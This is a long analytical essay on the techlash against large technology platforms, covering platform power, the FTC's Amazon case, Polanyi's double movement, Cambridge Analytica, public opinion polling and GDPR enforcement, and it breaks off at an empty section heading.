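# The techlash against large platforms as a test of societal self-protection

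## What the techlash is and what it can test

The techlash is the strong and widespread negative reaction to the power of large technology companies, chiefly Google, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Apple. The word dates from 2013, but most accounts say the reaction began in 2016. Since then, legislators in Europe and the United States have passed laws on privacy, competition and child safety with these companies in mind, and regulators, states and families have taken the companies to court. The techlash bears on an old question in social theory about whether, and how well, societies protect themselves when a market or a private company gains too much power over them.

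### The word

"Techlash" combines "technology" and "backlash". Oxford Languages' *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) traced it to the title of a November 2013 article in The Economist, where it still had a hyphen. An isolated earlier use appeared in Advertising Age in 2000, where the word meant a dislike of all things digital. O'Toole (2019) reproduced that passage in *techlash*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

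The Economist's columnist Adrian Wooldridge predicted a "peasants' revolt against the sovereigns of cyberspace" for 2014. The American Interest's *Occupy Silicon Valley* (2014) recalled the phrase that January, after protesters marched to the Berkeley home of a Google developer. In *The coming tech-lash*, Wooldridge (2013) objected to the founders' wealth, their companies' tax avoidance and small payrolls, their oligopolies, and the data they had passed to the National Security Agency. This original complaint, which did not include elections or children, looks unfamiliar now.

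The word "techlash" came into general use in 2018. In January The Economist ran an editorial and a long briefing on the subject in one issue, and the technology critic John Naughton noted them in a blog post titled *The 'techlash' goes mainstream* (2018). By the end of the year Oxford had put the word on its Word of the Year shortlist, citing above all the misuse of Facebook users' data in political campaigns. By then two Microsoft executives, Smith and Browne, had also described it as commonly used in *Today in Technology*. RealClearPolicy's *COVID-19 Killed the 'Techlash'* (2020) counted more than 600 news articles with the word in 2019. Its title was premature, since four months later the European Commission proposed the two most ambitious platform laws yet written.

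Atkinson, Brake and colleagues (2019), in *A Policymaker's Guide to the "Techlash"*, found Oxford's definition of the term too narrow and also counted hostility to e-scooters, delivery robots and facial recognition. Those disputes are about devices, and a ban on scooters is little evidence of whether anyone can restrain Google. Even in the narrower sense, the techlash was never one movement with one demand. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Republicans accused the platforms of political bias while Democratic presidential candidates wanted to break them up.

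### Where platform power comes from

A large platform is a company that connects many users, sellers, advertisers or developers through an online service and sets the terms on which they interact. Platform power is the company's ability to set terms that users, rivals and governments cannot easily refuse or escape.

Much of this power rests on network effects, the tendency of a service to become more valuable to each user as more people use it. In a marketplace, more sellers attract more buyers, who attract more sellers, as The Economist's *How to tame the tech titans* (2018) explained using the example of Amazon. Even a rival with a better site and lower fees starts with few goods and few shoppers, so nobody gains much by moving there first. Past some point the market tips, and most people use one service because most other people do. Cioffi, Kenney and Zysman (2022), in *Platform power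 and regulatory politics*, warn against treating network effects as the whole explanation, since the companies also bought their competitors and governments let them.

A company that controls defaults in one market can use them to gain power in another. The company behind a phone's operating system can influence which search engine, browser or map a new owner finds on the screen, and many owners never change them. The Economist's *The techlash against Amazon, Facebook and Google* (2018) noted that Google faced possible European charges for forcing makers of Android phones to include its apps. Platforms can also use data to spot potential rivals early. Facebook did this with Onavo, a little-known app it owned that tracked what people did on their smartphones. One potential rival it spotted this way was the messaging service WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014 for $22 billion.

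The power to set terms is the least familiar of these and probably the most important. Staab, Sieron and Piétron (2022), in *Counter-Hegemonic Neoliberalism*, argue that a dominant platform owns the market rather than just having power in it. They describe four ways the owner exercises control. It collects the data on every transaction, decides who may trade and in what order their goods appear, influences prices, and enforces performance standards through ratings that outsiders cannot inspect. Like an ordinary monopolist, the owner of a marketplace can charge too much for its own product, but it can also change what it costs everyone else to sell theirs.

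### A seller who cannot leave

The case of Amazon's independent sellers shows how these elements are connected. In September 2023, 17 states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, sued Amazon. Much of what follows is allegation, and Amazon disputes it.

Sellers need their goods to qualify for Prime, Amazon's membership program with fast delivery, because shoppers hardly see goods without the Prime badge. To qualify, sellers must in practice pay Amazon to store and ship the goods. Amazon raised those fulfillment fees by about 30% in two years, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins's summary of the complaint. Sellers also pay advertising fees, which the FTC calls virtually necessary. The agency alleges that Amazon takes a total of close to half of every dollar from the typical seller who uses its fulfillment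 service.

*The Federal Antitrust Case Against Amazon* (2023), an explainer from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), a longstanding critic of the company, describes why few Amazon sellers try charging less on other sites. Amazon's software looks for lower prices elsewhere. When it finds one, Amazon demotes the item in search results or bars the seller from the Buy Box, the panel on a product page where shoppers make most purchases. According to ILSR, most sellers get 80 to 90% of their revenue from Amazon.

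An example with invented numbers shows the trap. Suppose a seller moves 1,000 units a month at $20 each. It sells 850 on Amazon, where fees take half, and 150 on its own site, where selling and shipping take 30%. Before paying for the goods, the seller keeps $8,500 from Amazon and $2,100 from its site, or $10,600 in total. If it charged $15 on its own site, it would keep $10.50 a unit, slightly more than the $10 it keeps on Amazon, and the shopper would save $5. But if the seller loses its Amazon sales because of the lower price, it must sell about 1,010 units a month on its own site to make the same income, nearly seven times what it sells there now. So the seller charges $20 everywhere. Rival marketplaces then can't win shoppers with lower prices, however low their fees, and Amazon keeps its position. One seller told the FTC, "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it."

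Amazon says its fulfillment fees are on average 30% below the standard shipping rates of other logistics companies, Retail Dive reported. It also argues that a successful suit would force it to feature higher prices and offer slower delivery. The rate comparison may well be right, but it does not settle the matter, because a seller can be unable to decline a service even when it is good value.

No court has yet decided the case. Action Network's *Tell the FTC and Your State Attorney General*, a campaign page from the autumn of 2026, gives the trial date as March 29, 2027, but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether that date can hold. Sellers interviewed in Knox's *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (2026) said that fees and policies had become worse since the suit began. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent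 Auctions* reports that the FTC and 22 states brought another case in September 2026, alleging that Amazon secretly overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion through the way it set ad prices.

### The double movement

The idea that societies push back against this sort of power owes most to the economic historian Karl Polanyi and his 1944 book *The Great Transformation*. Polanyi studied England during the industrial revolution. Factories needed steady supplies of labor, land and money, so people began to treat all three as goods for sale, although nobody had produced them for that purpose. This damaged ordinary life, and people demanded protections such as limits on factory hours. Polanyi used the term "double movement" for the spread of markets and the protective countermovement against it.

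Grabher and König (2020), in *Disruption, Embedded*, object to reading Polanyi's countermovement as a law of nature, in which society is hurt and then heals. The historical countermovements were inconsistent and often at odds with one another, and Polanyi himself thought that measures against the market, including fascism, could endanger society in a new way.

Cioffi and colleagues apply the scheme to platforms. In their account, the first movement lasted about 25 years, during which the companies grew faster than governments could follow, helped by a belief that the internet needed little regulation. The second began around 2019 and 2020. They attribute much of the delay to competition law, which acts after the event and one case at a time. A company can expect the market to tip in its favour before a regulator finishes its case, and can then pay the fine and keep the market. They therefore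 expected governments to move toward general rules that apply in advance, and saw the beginnings of this in the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. Both were still proposals when they wrote, so their expectations can be checked against what happened.

Cioffi and colleagues also argue that the interests behind the opposition to the platforms are often "as narrowly economistic" as those of the giants, so they do not treat the opponents as the voice of society. Walmart and Target oppose Amazon, newspapers oppose Facebook, and local car dealers oppose online car sales. Microsoft backed rules that would make platforms pay for news, partly to attack Google. Atkinson and colleagues, who write for a think tank friendly to the industry and agree with Cioffi and colleagues on little else, say the same about retailers and newspapers.

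Because companies may support a law for selfish reasons, its passage alone is poor evidence of self-protection. The law may only have moved money from one group of companies to another. Detailed rules can even help the largest platforms, because small challengers can't afford the same compliance staff. A rule can still be good when its supporters are selfish, and car dealers, for example, may be right about a competitor even if they object for the wrong reasons.

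### What would count as self-protection working

The double movement in its loose form is hard to refute, because any new law counts as confirmation and the absence of one can be taken to mean that the countermovement has not arrived yet. A usable test needs criteria for success that are set beforehand.

Societal self-protection should proceed in four stages. First, people notice a harm and can point to evidence of it. Second, they mobilize through campaigns, lawsuits, elections or lobbying. Third, laws or court orders impose binding rules on the company. Fourth, those rules measurably change the company's power. The order can vary. A company that sees a law coming may change its conduct early, as some did in 2017 when they disclosed who paid for political advertisements before Congress required it. A change made under threat of a law still counts as a response, but promises that a company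 can withdraw when the threat passes do not amount to the third stage. The Amazon case has plainly reached the second stage but, three years after the FTC sued, not the third.

Even a full sequence would leave other explanations open. New competitors, rather than new rules, may have weakened the platforms. The companies have long said that users can easily switch to a better service, and MySpace and AltaVista both looked secure before competitors overtook them. If competition was the cause, a platform's market share should fall about as much in countries without new rules as in countries with them.

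Alternatively, the companies may have captured the response or outlasted it. The Economist's briefing mentioned the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in the 1880s to stop American railroads discriminating among farmers, and which became notorious for serving the industries it regulated. A company can outlast the response without such influence if it keeps appealing and has enough cash to pay the fines. In either case, the rules would be on the books and the companies would formally comply, but fees and market shares would be much the same as before.

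The alarm may also have been exaggerated. The Economist's editorial, though worried about competition, called much of the techlash misguided and the evidence linking smartphones to unhappiness weak. Atkinson and colleagues go further, attributing the mood to elites and activists. They recall the laws that once required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of a motor car, and point out that social media use kept rising. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research on press coverage appears in Techdirt's *Donald Trump Caused The Techlash*, takes the concerns seriously but thinks critics' overstatement made them easier to dismiss. If the harms were small, a slow and partial response would be sound judgment rather than failure.

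Rising use of a platform does not show whether people are content with it or locked in. Where network effects are strong, people stay with a service they dislike because their friends or customers are on it. Amazon's sellers also kept selling there. Direct evidence of harm can partly distinguish contentment from lock-in, but the strength of that evidence differs considerably between issues such as seller fees and teenage depression.

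People also often use "power changed" to describe three different results. The first is a change in conduct, as when Amazon stops demoting sellers who charge less elsewhere. The second is a change in market position, which appears in market shares, revenue and the strength of rivals, as when sellers come to earn half their income from Amazon instead of 85%. The third is a change in who sets the terms, as when Amazon can no longer set fees and rankings alone because a regulator, a court or sellers' real ability to leave constrains it.

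A company can lose control over its terms without losing its market position, and the reverse can also happen. The American antitrust case against Microsoft, which began in the 1990s, obliged the company to disclose details of Windows to rival software makers. Microsoft no longer controlled all of its terms, yet by 2018 it was worth more than three times what it had been at the turn of the century. MySpace lost almost all of its market position without any regulator's intervention, and its users moved to Facebook, where another company set the terms.

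## 2010 to 2018: from early warnings to public alarm

When MySpace's users moved to Facebook in the late 2000s, neither company had many legal duties toward them. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe had written the main rules for online services before either company existed, and they had wanted a young industry to grow.

### The permissive starting point

The American rule grew out of two conflicting court decisions. In 1991 a federal judge in New York found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for defamatory material it carried, because it did not review the material first. In 1995 a state judge ruled that its rival Prodigy could be sued for defamation as a publisher, because it did screen its message boards. Together, the decisions gave services a reason not to screen posts. Congress removed that incentive with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act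 of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post and lets the service remove posts in good faith without losing this protection. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the section broadly, ruling that it protected America Online from a suit by a man who said the company had been slow to remove false posts about him after he complained.

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave companies less protection from liability. A company that hosted users' material escaped liability only if it did not know the material was illegal, or removed it promptly after finding out. But governments could not order services to monitor everything their users posted, and a company answered mainly to the member state where it had its European base.

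Neither law dealt with market power, which was a matter for competition agencies. In January 2013 the FTC's commissioners unanimously closed a 19-month inquiry into whether Google unfairly favored its own services in search results. They reasoned that Google could plausibly defend its changes as improvements for users. Google promised to stop a few other practices, such as copying rivals' reviews into its own pages. Two years later The Wall Street Journal obtained part of an internal report in which the agency's competition staff had recommended a lawsuit over some of those other practices, though not over search rankings. The European Commission continued its own Google inquiry, which it had opened in 2010.

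### Warnings before 2016

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalized feeds would hide opposing views. In 2014 researchers published an experiment in which Facebook had changed the emotional tone of what almost 700,000 users saw, without telling them. The effect on what they wrote was tiny, and most of the outcry was about the lack of consent.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about American surveillance, including a program that collected data from Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Apple and other companies. The companies denied giving the agency direct access to their servers. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) describe how the disclosures affected the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law then in draft. Companies had lobbied hard over the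 draft while the public ignored it. After the disclosures, newspapers in the five largest EU countries gave the subject far more attention, and public anger helped strengthen the draft.

In the United States, the companies' reputation hardly suffered. Two years after Snowden's disclosures, 71% of Americans still thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact* (2019).

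### From the 2016 votes to Cambridge Analytica

Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, and the United States elected Donald Trump that November. A week after the American vote, BuzzFeed News reported that the 20 most popular false election stories on Facebook had drawn about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments in the last three months of the campaign, compared with 7.4 million for the 20 most popular stories from major news outlets. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) reports that many commentators, as well as Hillary Clinton, blamed Facebook for the election result.

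BuzzFeed's comparison was weaker evidence than it seemed because it covered only the top 20 stories of each kind, although the major outlets published many more, and because a share or comment does not show that anyone changed their vote. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated in 2017 that the average American adult had seen perhaps one or a few false stories in the months around the election.

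In September 2017 Facebook said that fake accounts, probably run from Russia, had spent about $100,000 on some 3,000 advertisements. It linked the accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg. It then told Congress that as many as 126 million Americans might have seen the agency's unpaid posts over two years. That figure included anyone whose feed may have contained a single such post, and Facebook estimated that the posts made up about 1 in 23,000 items in people's feeds. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues compared the survey answers of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users with the accounts those people followed. They found that just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The companies had been slow to find the interference, but nobody has shown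 that it decided the 2016 election.

In March 2018 The New York Times and The Observer reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for the Trump campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Their main source was Christopher Wylie, a former employee of the consultancy. The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University. In 2014 Kogan paid people a few dollars each to take a personality test and connect it to their Facebook accounts through an app, and about 270,000 did so. At the time Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, most of whom did not know this was happening. Each test-taker had about 320 friends on average, and Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. Kogan collected names, birth dates, locations and the pages people had "liked", and used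 the likes to predict their personalities.

Facebook's rules had largely allowed Kogan to collect the data, but not to pass it to a consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted. It did not tell the people affected until 2018.

Wylie's account of how Cambridge Analytica got the data held up well, but the firm's claims about elections did not. It had told clients that it could move voters by matching messages to their personalities, and its critics often treated this claim as an admission. Trump campaign officials said that they had relied on the Republican Party's voter data instead. Britain's Information Commissioner, whose staff had seized Cambridge Analytica's files, concluded in 2020 that the firm's methods were mostly standard commercial ones and that some employees had privately doubted its public claims. The commissioner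 also found no work for the Brexit campaign beyond early inquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Broader research on campaigning also gives little reason to expect a large effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of about zero on Americans' choices in general elections.

We can therefore learn much more from the scandal about privacy than about persuasion. It led to a record fine for Facebook and helped California pass a privacy law within months. Culpepper and Thelen cite a poll of American adults, taken soon after the story broke, in which 56% named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least and 5% named Google, which came second.

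### How the press changed its tone

Nirit Weiss-Blatt set out to show that technology journalism was too soft on the industry. She proposed the study to the University of Southern California in October 2016, but when she analyzed a year of coverage, she found that 2017 was full of scandals and that friendly stories about products had given way to investigations of business practices. According to her summary in Techdirt, she combined media-monitoring software from MIT and Harvard with content analysis and interviews. She interviewed senior publicists and leading technology journalists from outlets including Reuters, Wired and The New York Times.

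The journalists all traced the change in coverage to Trump's election, although it was not the story they had written about most. One said that coverage would have been milder if Clinton had won, because both technology journalists and technology workers disliked Trump. By this account, industry insiders also became more willing to talk to reporters. Weiss-Blatt identifies BuzzFeed's article as the start of the chain of events. She considers the joint appearance of Facebook, Google and Twitter before Congress a year later more alarming than any one company's testimony would have been.

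The coverage in 2017 suggested a wider set of causes, since reporters were also writing about the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, the WannaCry cyberattack, false stories after the mass shooting in Las Vegas, and Susan Fowler's account of sexual harassment at Uber. The companies answered very different accusations in much the same way. They presented themselves as victims of bad actors, apologized, listed their past good work and promised more of it. These responses annoyed their critics further.

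Weiss-Blatt's evidence shows more clearly that the tone changed than why it did. The journalists and publicists were recalling events they had taken part in, and her summary gives no counts of favorable and hostile articles. Some of the stories also had little to do with platform power, since Equifax is not a platform and a hostile workplace would be wrong in a company of any size.

### Protest inside the companies

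In 2018 some of the sharpest criticism came from employees. Journalists revealed that Google was helping the Defense Department analyze drone footage under a program called Project Maven. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building artificial intelligence for weapons. In November about 20,000 employees walked out over the company's generous treatment of executives accused of sexual harassment. Google then stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration. Workers at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce protested against contracts with immigration authorities or the police.

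Engineers had leverage that ordinary users lacked, because they were expensive to replace and could easily find other jobs, but it did not last. Two organizers of the Google walkout left in 2019 and alleged retaliation, which the company denied. Large layoffs from late 2022 made jobs in the industry less secure. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons. Green had already observed in 2021 that engineers who protest often resign or lose their place while the project continues. The 2018 protesters changed Google's conduct, but they had no way to hold the company to its promise once their leverage weakened.

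### What the public thought

Between 2015 and 2019, the share of Americans who told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% to 50%. Negative views rose from 17% to 33%, and positive views fell by similar amounts in both parties. Pew Research Center (2024) found 53% positive and 44% negative in January 2024. The 2019 and 2024 figures are not quite comparable, because 18% of respondents gave a mixed answer or no opinion in 2019 and hardly anyone did in 2024.

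Other survey questions produce different results, partly because they ask about different things. Pew Research Center asks about the "power and influence in politics" of social media companies, and whether the government should regulate major technology companies more than now, less, or the same. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 142 Topline* (2024) gives the wording of both questions. Gallup asks people how much confidence they have in "large technology companies", with answers from "a great deal" to "very little", and its *June Wave 1 Final Topline* (2026) gives each year's result. The public relations firm Edelman asks people in many countries whether they trust technology businesses "to do what is right". Brookings' *Techlash continues to batter technology sector* reports Edelman's figures up to 2021.

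| Measure | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Social media companies have too much political power, US (Pew Research Center) | 72% (2020) | 78% (February 2024) |
| Regulate major technology companies more, US (Pew Research Center) | 51% (2018), 47% (2020), 56% (2021), 44% (2022) | 51% (February 2024) |
| A great deal or quite a lot of confidence, US (Gallup) | 32% (2020), 26% (2022), 27% (2024), 24% (2025) | 20% (June 2026) |
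| Trust in the technology sector, US (Brookings) | 78% (2012) | 57% (2021) |
| Trust in the technology sector, worldwide (Brookings) | 77% (2012) | 68% (2021) |

Dislike of the companies grew much more clearly than demand for regulation, which was the same in Pew's series in 2024 as in 2018. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) found a higher figure, with 67% of American adult citizens wanting more regulation of technology companies. The difference does not show that demand rose, because YouGov let people choose between "much" and "somewhat" more regulation, which may draw in those with mild views.

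The decline in Gallup's figures also needs some care, because Americans have lost confidence in most institutions, and many had unusually high ratings in 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Still, technology companies lost 12 points between 2020 and 2026, while newspapers lost seven and big business two. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* also reports that the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in technology companies jumped from 32% to 41% in the last year, while no other institution had such a surge. Some of this may reflect feelings about artificial intelligence rather than about platforms. Young adults were the most negative, with 56% of those aged 18 to 34 having very little confidence, compared with 27% of those 55 and over.

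Edelman's question is the least useful for judging platforms, because the "technology sector" also includes makers of chips and laptops. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports Edelman figures showing that global trust in technology companies fell another three points in 2026. Trust in social media rose a little but remained the lowest of any business category.

### Why anger did not become exit

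After the Cambridge Analytica story, "delete Facebook" became a popular slogan. In a mid-2018 Pew survey, 26% of American Facebook users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year. Yet 69% of American adults used Facebook in early 2019, nearly the same share as a year before, and the company's revenue rose by 37% in 2018.

Culpepper and Thelen think that users' attachment also protects platforms politically. They use the term "platform power" more narrowly than most writers, to mean the political influence a company gains when large numbers of consumers depend on it. Political scientists usually explain business influence by lobbying and donations, or by politicians' fear that companies will stop investing and cut jobs. Google and Facebook lobby heavily, but they employ relatively few people, and nobody expects them to stop investing in their own services. Politicians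 have more reason to fear voters who might lose next-day delivery or free search. Electricity monopolies lack this protection because customers need them but feel no affection for them, and are happy for the state to keep prices down.

Some companies mobilize this support openly. Uber put a button in its app so riders could object to proposed city rules. *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*, Good Authority's interview with Thelen, gives the example of Google, which used its services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. The tactic failed in India, where Facebook spent $45 million on a publicity campaign for Free Basics, a free but restricted internet service. The telecommunications regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an opinion poll, and ruled against the service in 2016.

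Culpepper and Thelen compare consumers' support for platforms to the "permissive consensus" that once let European leaders deepen the EU without much public objection. Such support lasts only while people see no serious conflict with their own interests or values. The Snowden revelations and the Cambridge Analytica scandal made users see that the companies' interests differed from theirs. In Denmark, a trade union got people to think as taxpayers rather than as Uber passengers. It commissioned comic videos suggesting that Uber drivers evaded the taxes that fund the welfare state, and these drew 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people.

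These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, as Culpepper and Thelen largely acknowledge. Their evidence of affection also dates from when the companies were more popular. In 2018 Facebook still ranked fifth in YouGov's global brand ranking, and more Americans wanted technology companies (56%) than the government (39%) to restrict false information online. Americans' confidence in the companies has since fallen a long way. If affection were the platforms' main protection, they should now be much easier to regulate. Culpepper and Thelen doubted that consumers could restrain the companies for long, because consumer anger fades. They expected courts and competition authorities, which are less exposed to consumer pressure, to lead any durable change.

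People may also depend on a service they don't like. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In the summer of 2023, they asked TikTok and Instagram users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw a sum at random and offer it only to those who had said they would accept that much.

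If everyone else stayed on the platform, the average user wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The economists then asked users to suppose that other participating students at their university had also received offers to leave. The prices dropped to $39 and $37, roughly what one would expect from network effects. Finally, they asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at once, including the respondent's own. The average TikTok user would pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6.

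Algebra shows why people stay. Let *u*(1) be the value to a student of using TikTok while others use it, and *u*(0) the value of staying off it while others use it, with the value of a campus without TikTok set at zero. The first answer means that *u*(1) − *u*(0) = $55, and the last that *u*(1) = −$24, so *u*(0) = −$79. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off now and would be $79 worse off as the only one to quit. Staying is therefore the sensible choice for each student, although the average student would be better off if all of them left. The same calculation for Instagram puts the value of quitting alone at −$53.

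When the economists asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave as their main reason. The economists also ran the same experiment with map apps, which people mostly use alone. Only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without these apps, so general hostility to technology companies can't explain the results.

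The exact sums deserve less weight than the pattern. Bursztyn and colleagues note that only 57% of students who began the TikTok survey, and 46% for Instagram, chose to take part in the deactivation study, and these students may have been unusually keen to quit. Participants also saw only about a 45% chance that the campus-wide Instagram deactivation would happen. The results also differ between platforms. More TikTok users would pay for a joint deactivation (60%) than said they would prefer a world without TikTok (33%), while for Instagram the order was reversed (46% and 57%).

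Even so, the experiment weakens the argument that people must be content with social media because they keep using it. A new competitor would not necessarily help, since students could feel just as pressured to join it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) therefore favor restricting design features that make people afraid of being left out, even in competitive markets. The finding also complicates Culpepper and Thelen's theory, because users caught in such a trap might welcome a rule that applied to everyone. The finding probably does not extend to Google Search or Amazon, which are useful to a person whether or not their friends use them.

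### A quarrel between the press and the industry?

Some defenders of the industry think the public was never very angry. David Dagan of the Niskanen Center quotes the investor Erik Torenberg, who sees the techlash as a fight between technology companies and the media. Mercatus Center's *Amidst "Techlash," Many Americans Still View Technology Industry in a Positive Light* makes a similar case, citing a Pew poll from late 2017, after a year of hostile coverage. In that poll, 42% of Americans named technology as the biggest improvement to life in the past 50 years, while only 14% named medicine and health. Edelman's figures also give this view some support, since worldwide trust in the technology sector was 74% in 2018, the same as in 2016.

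People can be grateful for technology and still object to particular companies. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 76% said computers had been good for society, but only 26% said the same of social media. In a Pew Research Center (2024) survey, 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said social media companies had too much political power. The parties have different grievances, with Republicans much more likely to complain of bias against conservatives, so it is hard to see both as simply repeating what they read in newspapers.

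The public had little confidence in the press either. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 17% had confidence in newspapers and 14% in television news, both slightly less than in large technology companies. The press may still have influenced them, since people can absorb a story from a source they distrust, and few would have heard of Cambridge Analytica without newspapers. In the YouGov survey, 53% of respondents said social media had been bad for society, but only 30% said it had been bad for their own lives. Some of the alarm must therefore rest on what people have heard about others, possibly through the press. But 30% is still a large share to report harm to themselves, and people can recognize such harm without learning of it from the press.

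## 2012 to 2026: privacy law in Europe and the United States

The GDPR, Europe's main privacy law, became famous during the techlash but predates it. The European Commission proposed it on January 25, 2012, according to *Modernisation & reform proposal for Data Protection*, a notice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, wanted to replace a 1995 directive that predated Google and that each country applied in its own way. The EU adopted the regulation on April 27, 2016, before the Brexit vote and Trump's election. Companies had two years to prepare, so the rules took effect on May 25, 2018, ten weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and looked like a response to it. Public anger over the Snowden disclosures had helped strengthen the draft. But the GDPR is weak evidence of how quickly a society can respond to the kind of alarm that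 followed 2016, because most of the work on the law was done before that alarm.

### How the GDPR works

The regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, including a location or an online identifier such as a cookie. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), a company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Platforms mostly rely on three of them:

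- The person has consented.
- The company needs the data to perform a contract with the person, as a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel.
- The company has a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Consent is suspect if a company makes its service conditional on data the service does not need. People also have the right to see what a company holds about them, correct it, have it erased, take it elsewhere and object to its use.

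Fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Earlier penalties were much smaller. UC Davis' *Cambridge Analytica* notes that Facebook agreed to pay Britain's Information Commissioner £500,000 over Cambridge Analytica. This was the most that the old British law allowed, while the GDPR would have allowed a fine of more than $1.5 billion.

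National authorities enforce the rules. When a company operates in several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead. For Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok that is Ireland, and for Amazon it is Luxembourg. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the others. If one of them objects and the lead authority does not accept the objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The board normally decides by a two-thirds majority.

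### How long it took Facebook to ask for consent

On the day the GDPR took effect, Facebook stopped relying on consent for personalized advertising. It argued instead that such advertising was part of its contract with users, which it needed their data to perform. The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained the same day. Ireland's draft decision accepted Facebook's argument, but other authorities objected and the Board overruled Ireland. In January 2023 Ireland fined Meta €390 million.

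Meta then claimed legitimate interest as its legal basis, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected that claim in July 2023. In November 2023, five and a half years after the complaint, Meta began asking Europeans to agree to personalized advertising or pay about €10 a month for a version without ads.

Whether people consent freely when refusing costs money is still in dispute. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) reports that the Board's 2024 opinion set a very high bar for such offers. An Austrian court found a newspaper's version unlawful, partly because nearly every reader had consented, which the court took as a sign of pressure. When Apple made apps ask iPhone users for permission to track them, and refusing was free, most refused. But Britain's regulator welcomed Meta's offer in the UK, where the price started at close to half the EU level.

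### The fines

DLA Piper, a law firm, counted €7.1 billion in publicly known GDPR fines from May 2018 to January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in the most recent year. The total includes British fines and some fines that companies may since have overturned. Large technology companies received nine of the ten largest fines. Ireland imposed eight of those ten, and €4.04 billion in fines overall. TechCentral.ie's *European GDPR fines totalled approximately €1.2bn in 2025* (2026) reports that TikTok received the largest fine of 2025.

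| Company | Fine | Authority and date | Reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €1.2 billion | Ireland, May 2023 | Sending Europeans' data to the United States | A new EU-US agreement allowed the transfers |
| Amazon | €746 million | Luxembourg, 2021 | Targeted advertising without valid consent | A court upheld the fine in March 2025 |
| TikTok | €530 million | Ireland, April 2025 | Giving staff in China access to Europeans' data | TikTok appealed |

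The Meta and TikTok decisions concerned foreign governments' access to Europeans' data more than platform power. In 2020 Europe's top court had ruled that American surveillance law left Europeans' data without adequate protection, and Meta could not change American law. Ireland ordered the company to suspend data transfers to the United States within five months. The Commission approved a new agreement with the United States before that deadline, and the transfers continued. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the agreement in September 2025, and the French legislator who brought it has appealed.

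The record fine was only a little more than a quarter of what the law allowed, given Meta's revenue of about $117 billion in the previous year. Ireland had not wanted to fine Meta at all in that case, and in an earlier one it had proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million. The Board insisted on a tougher outcome in both cases, and WhatsApp's final fine was €225 million. Critics have long said that Ireland has reason to be lenient because it is a small country that gets so many jobs and so much tax revenue from these companies. The Board's procedure can correct for this, but it adds months or years to a case.

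The French regulator could act against Google without waiting for Ireland, because France's rules on cookies come from an older EU directive that has no lead authority. In January 2022 it fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies took more clicks than accepting them. Within months Google put a "reject all" button beside "accept all" on its search and YouTube pages in Europe. Google's fine was an eighth of Meta's record penalty, but it probably did more for ordinary users, because the regulator demanded one specific change and could check it by opening the page.

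### What changed for users

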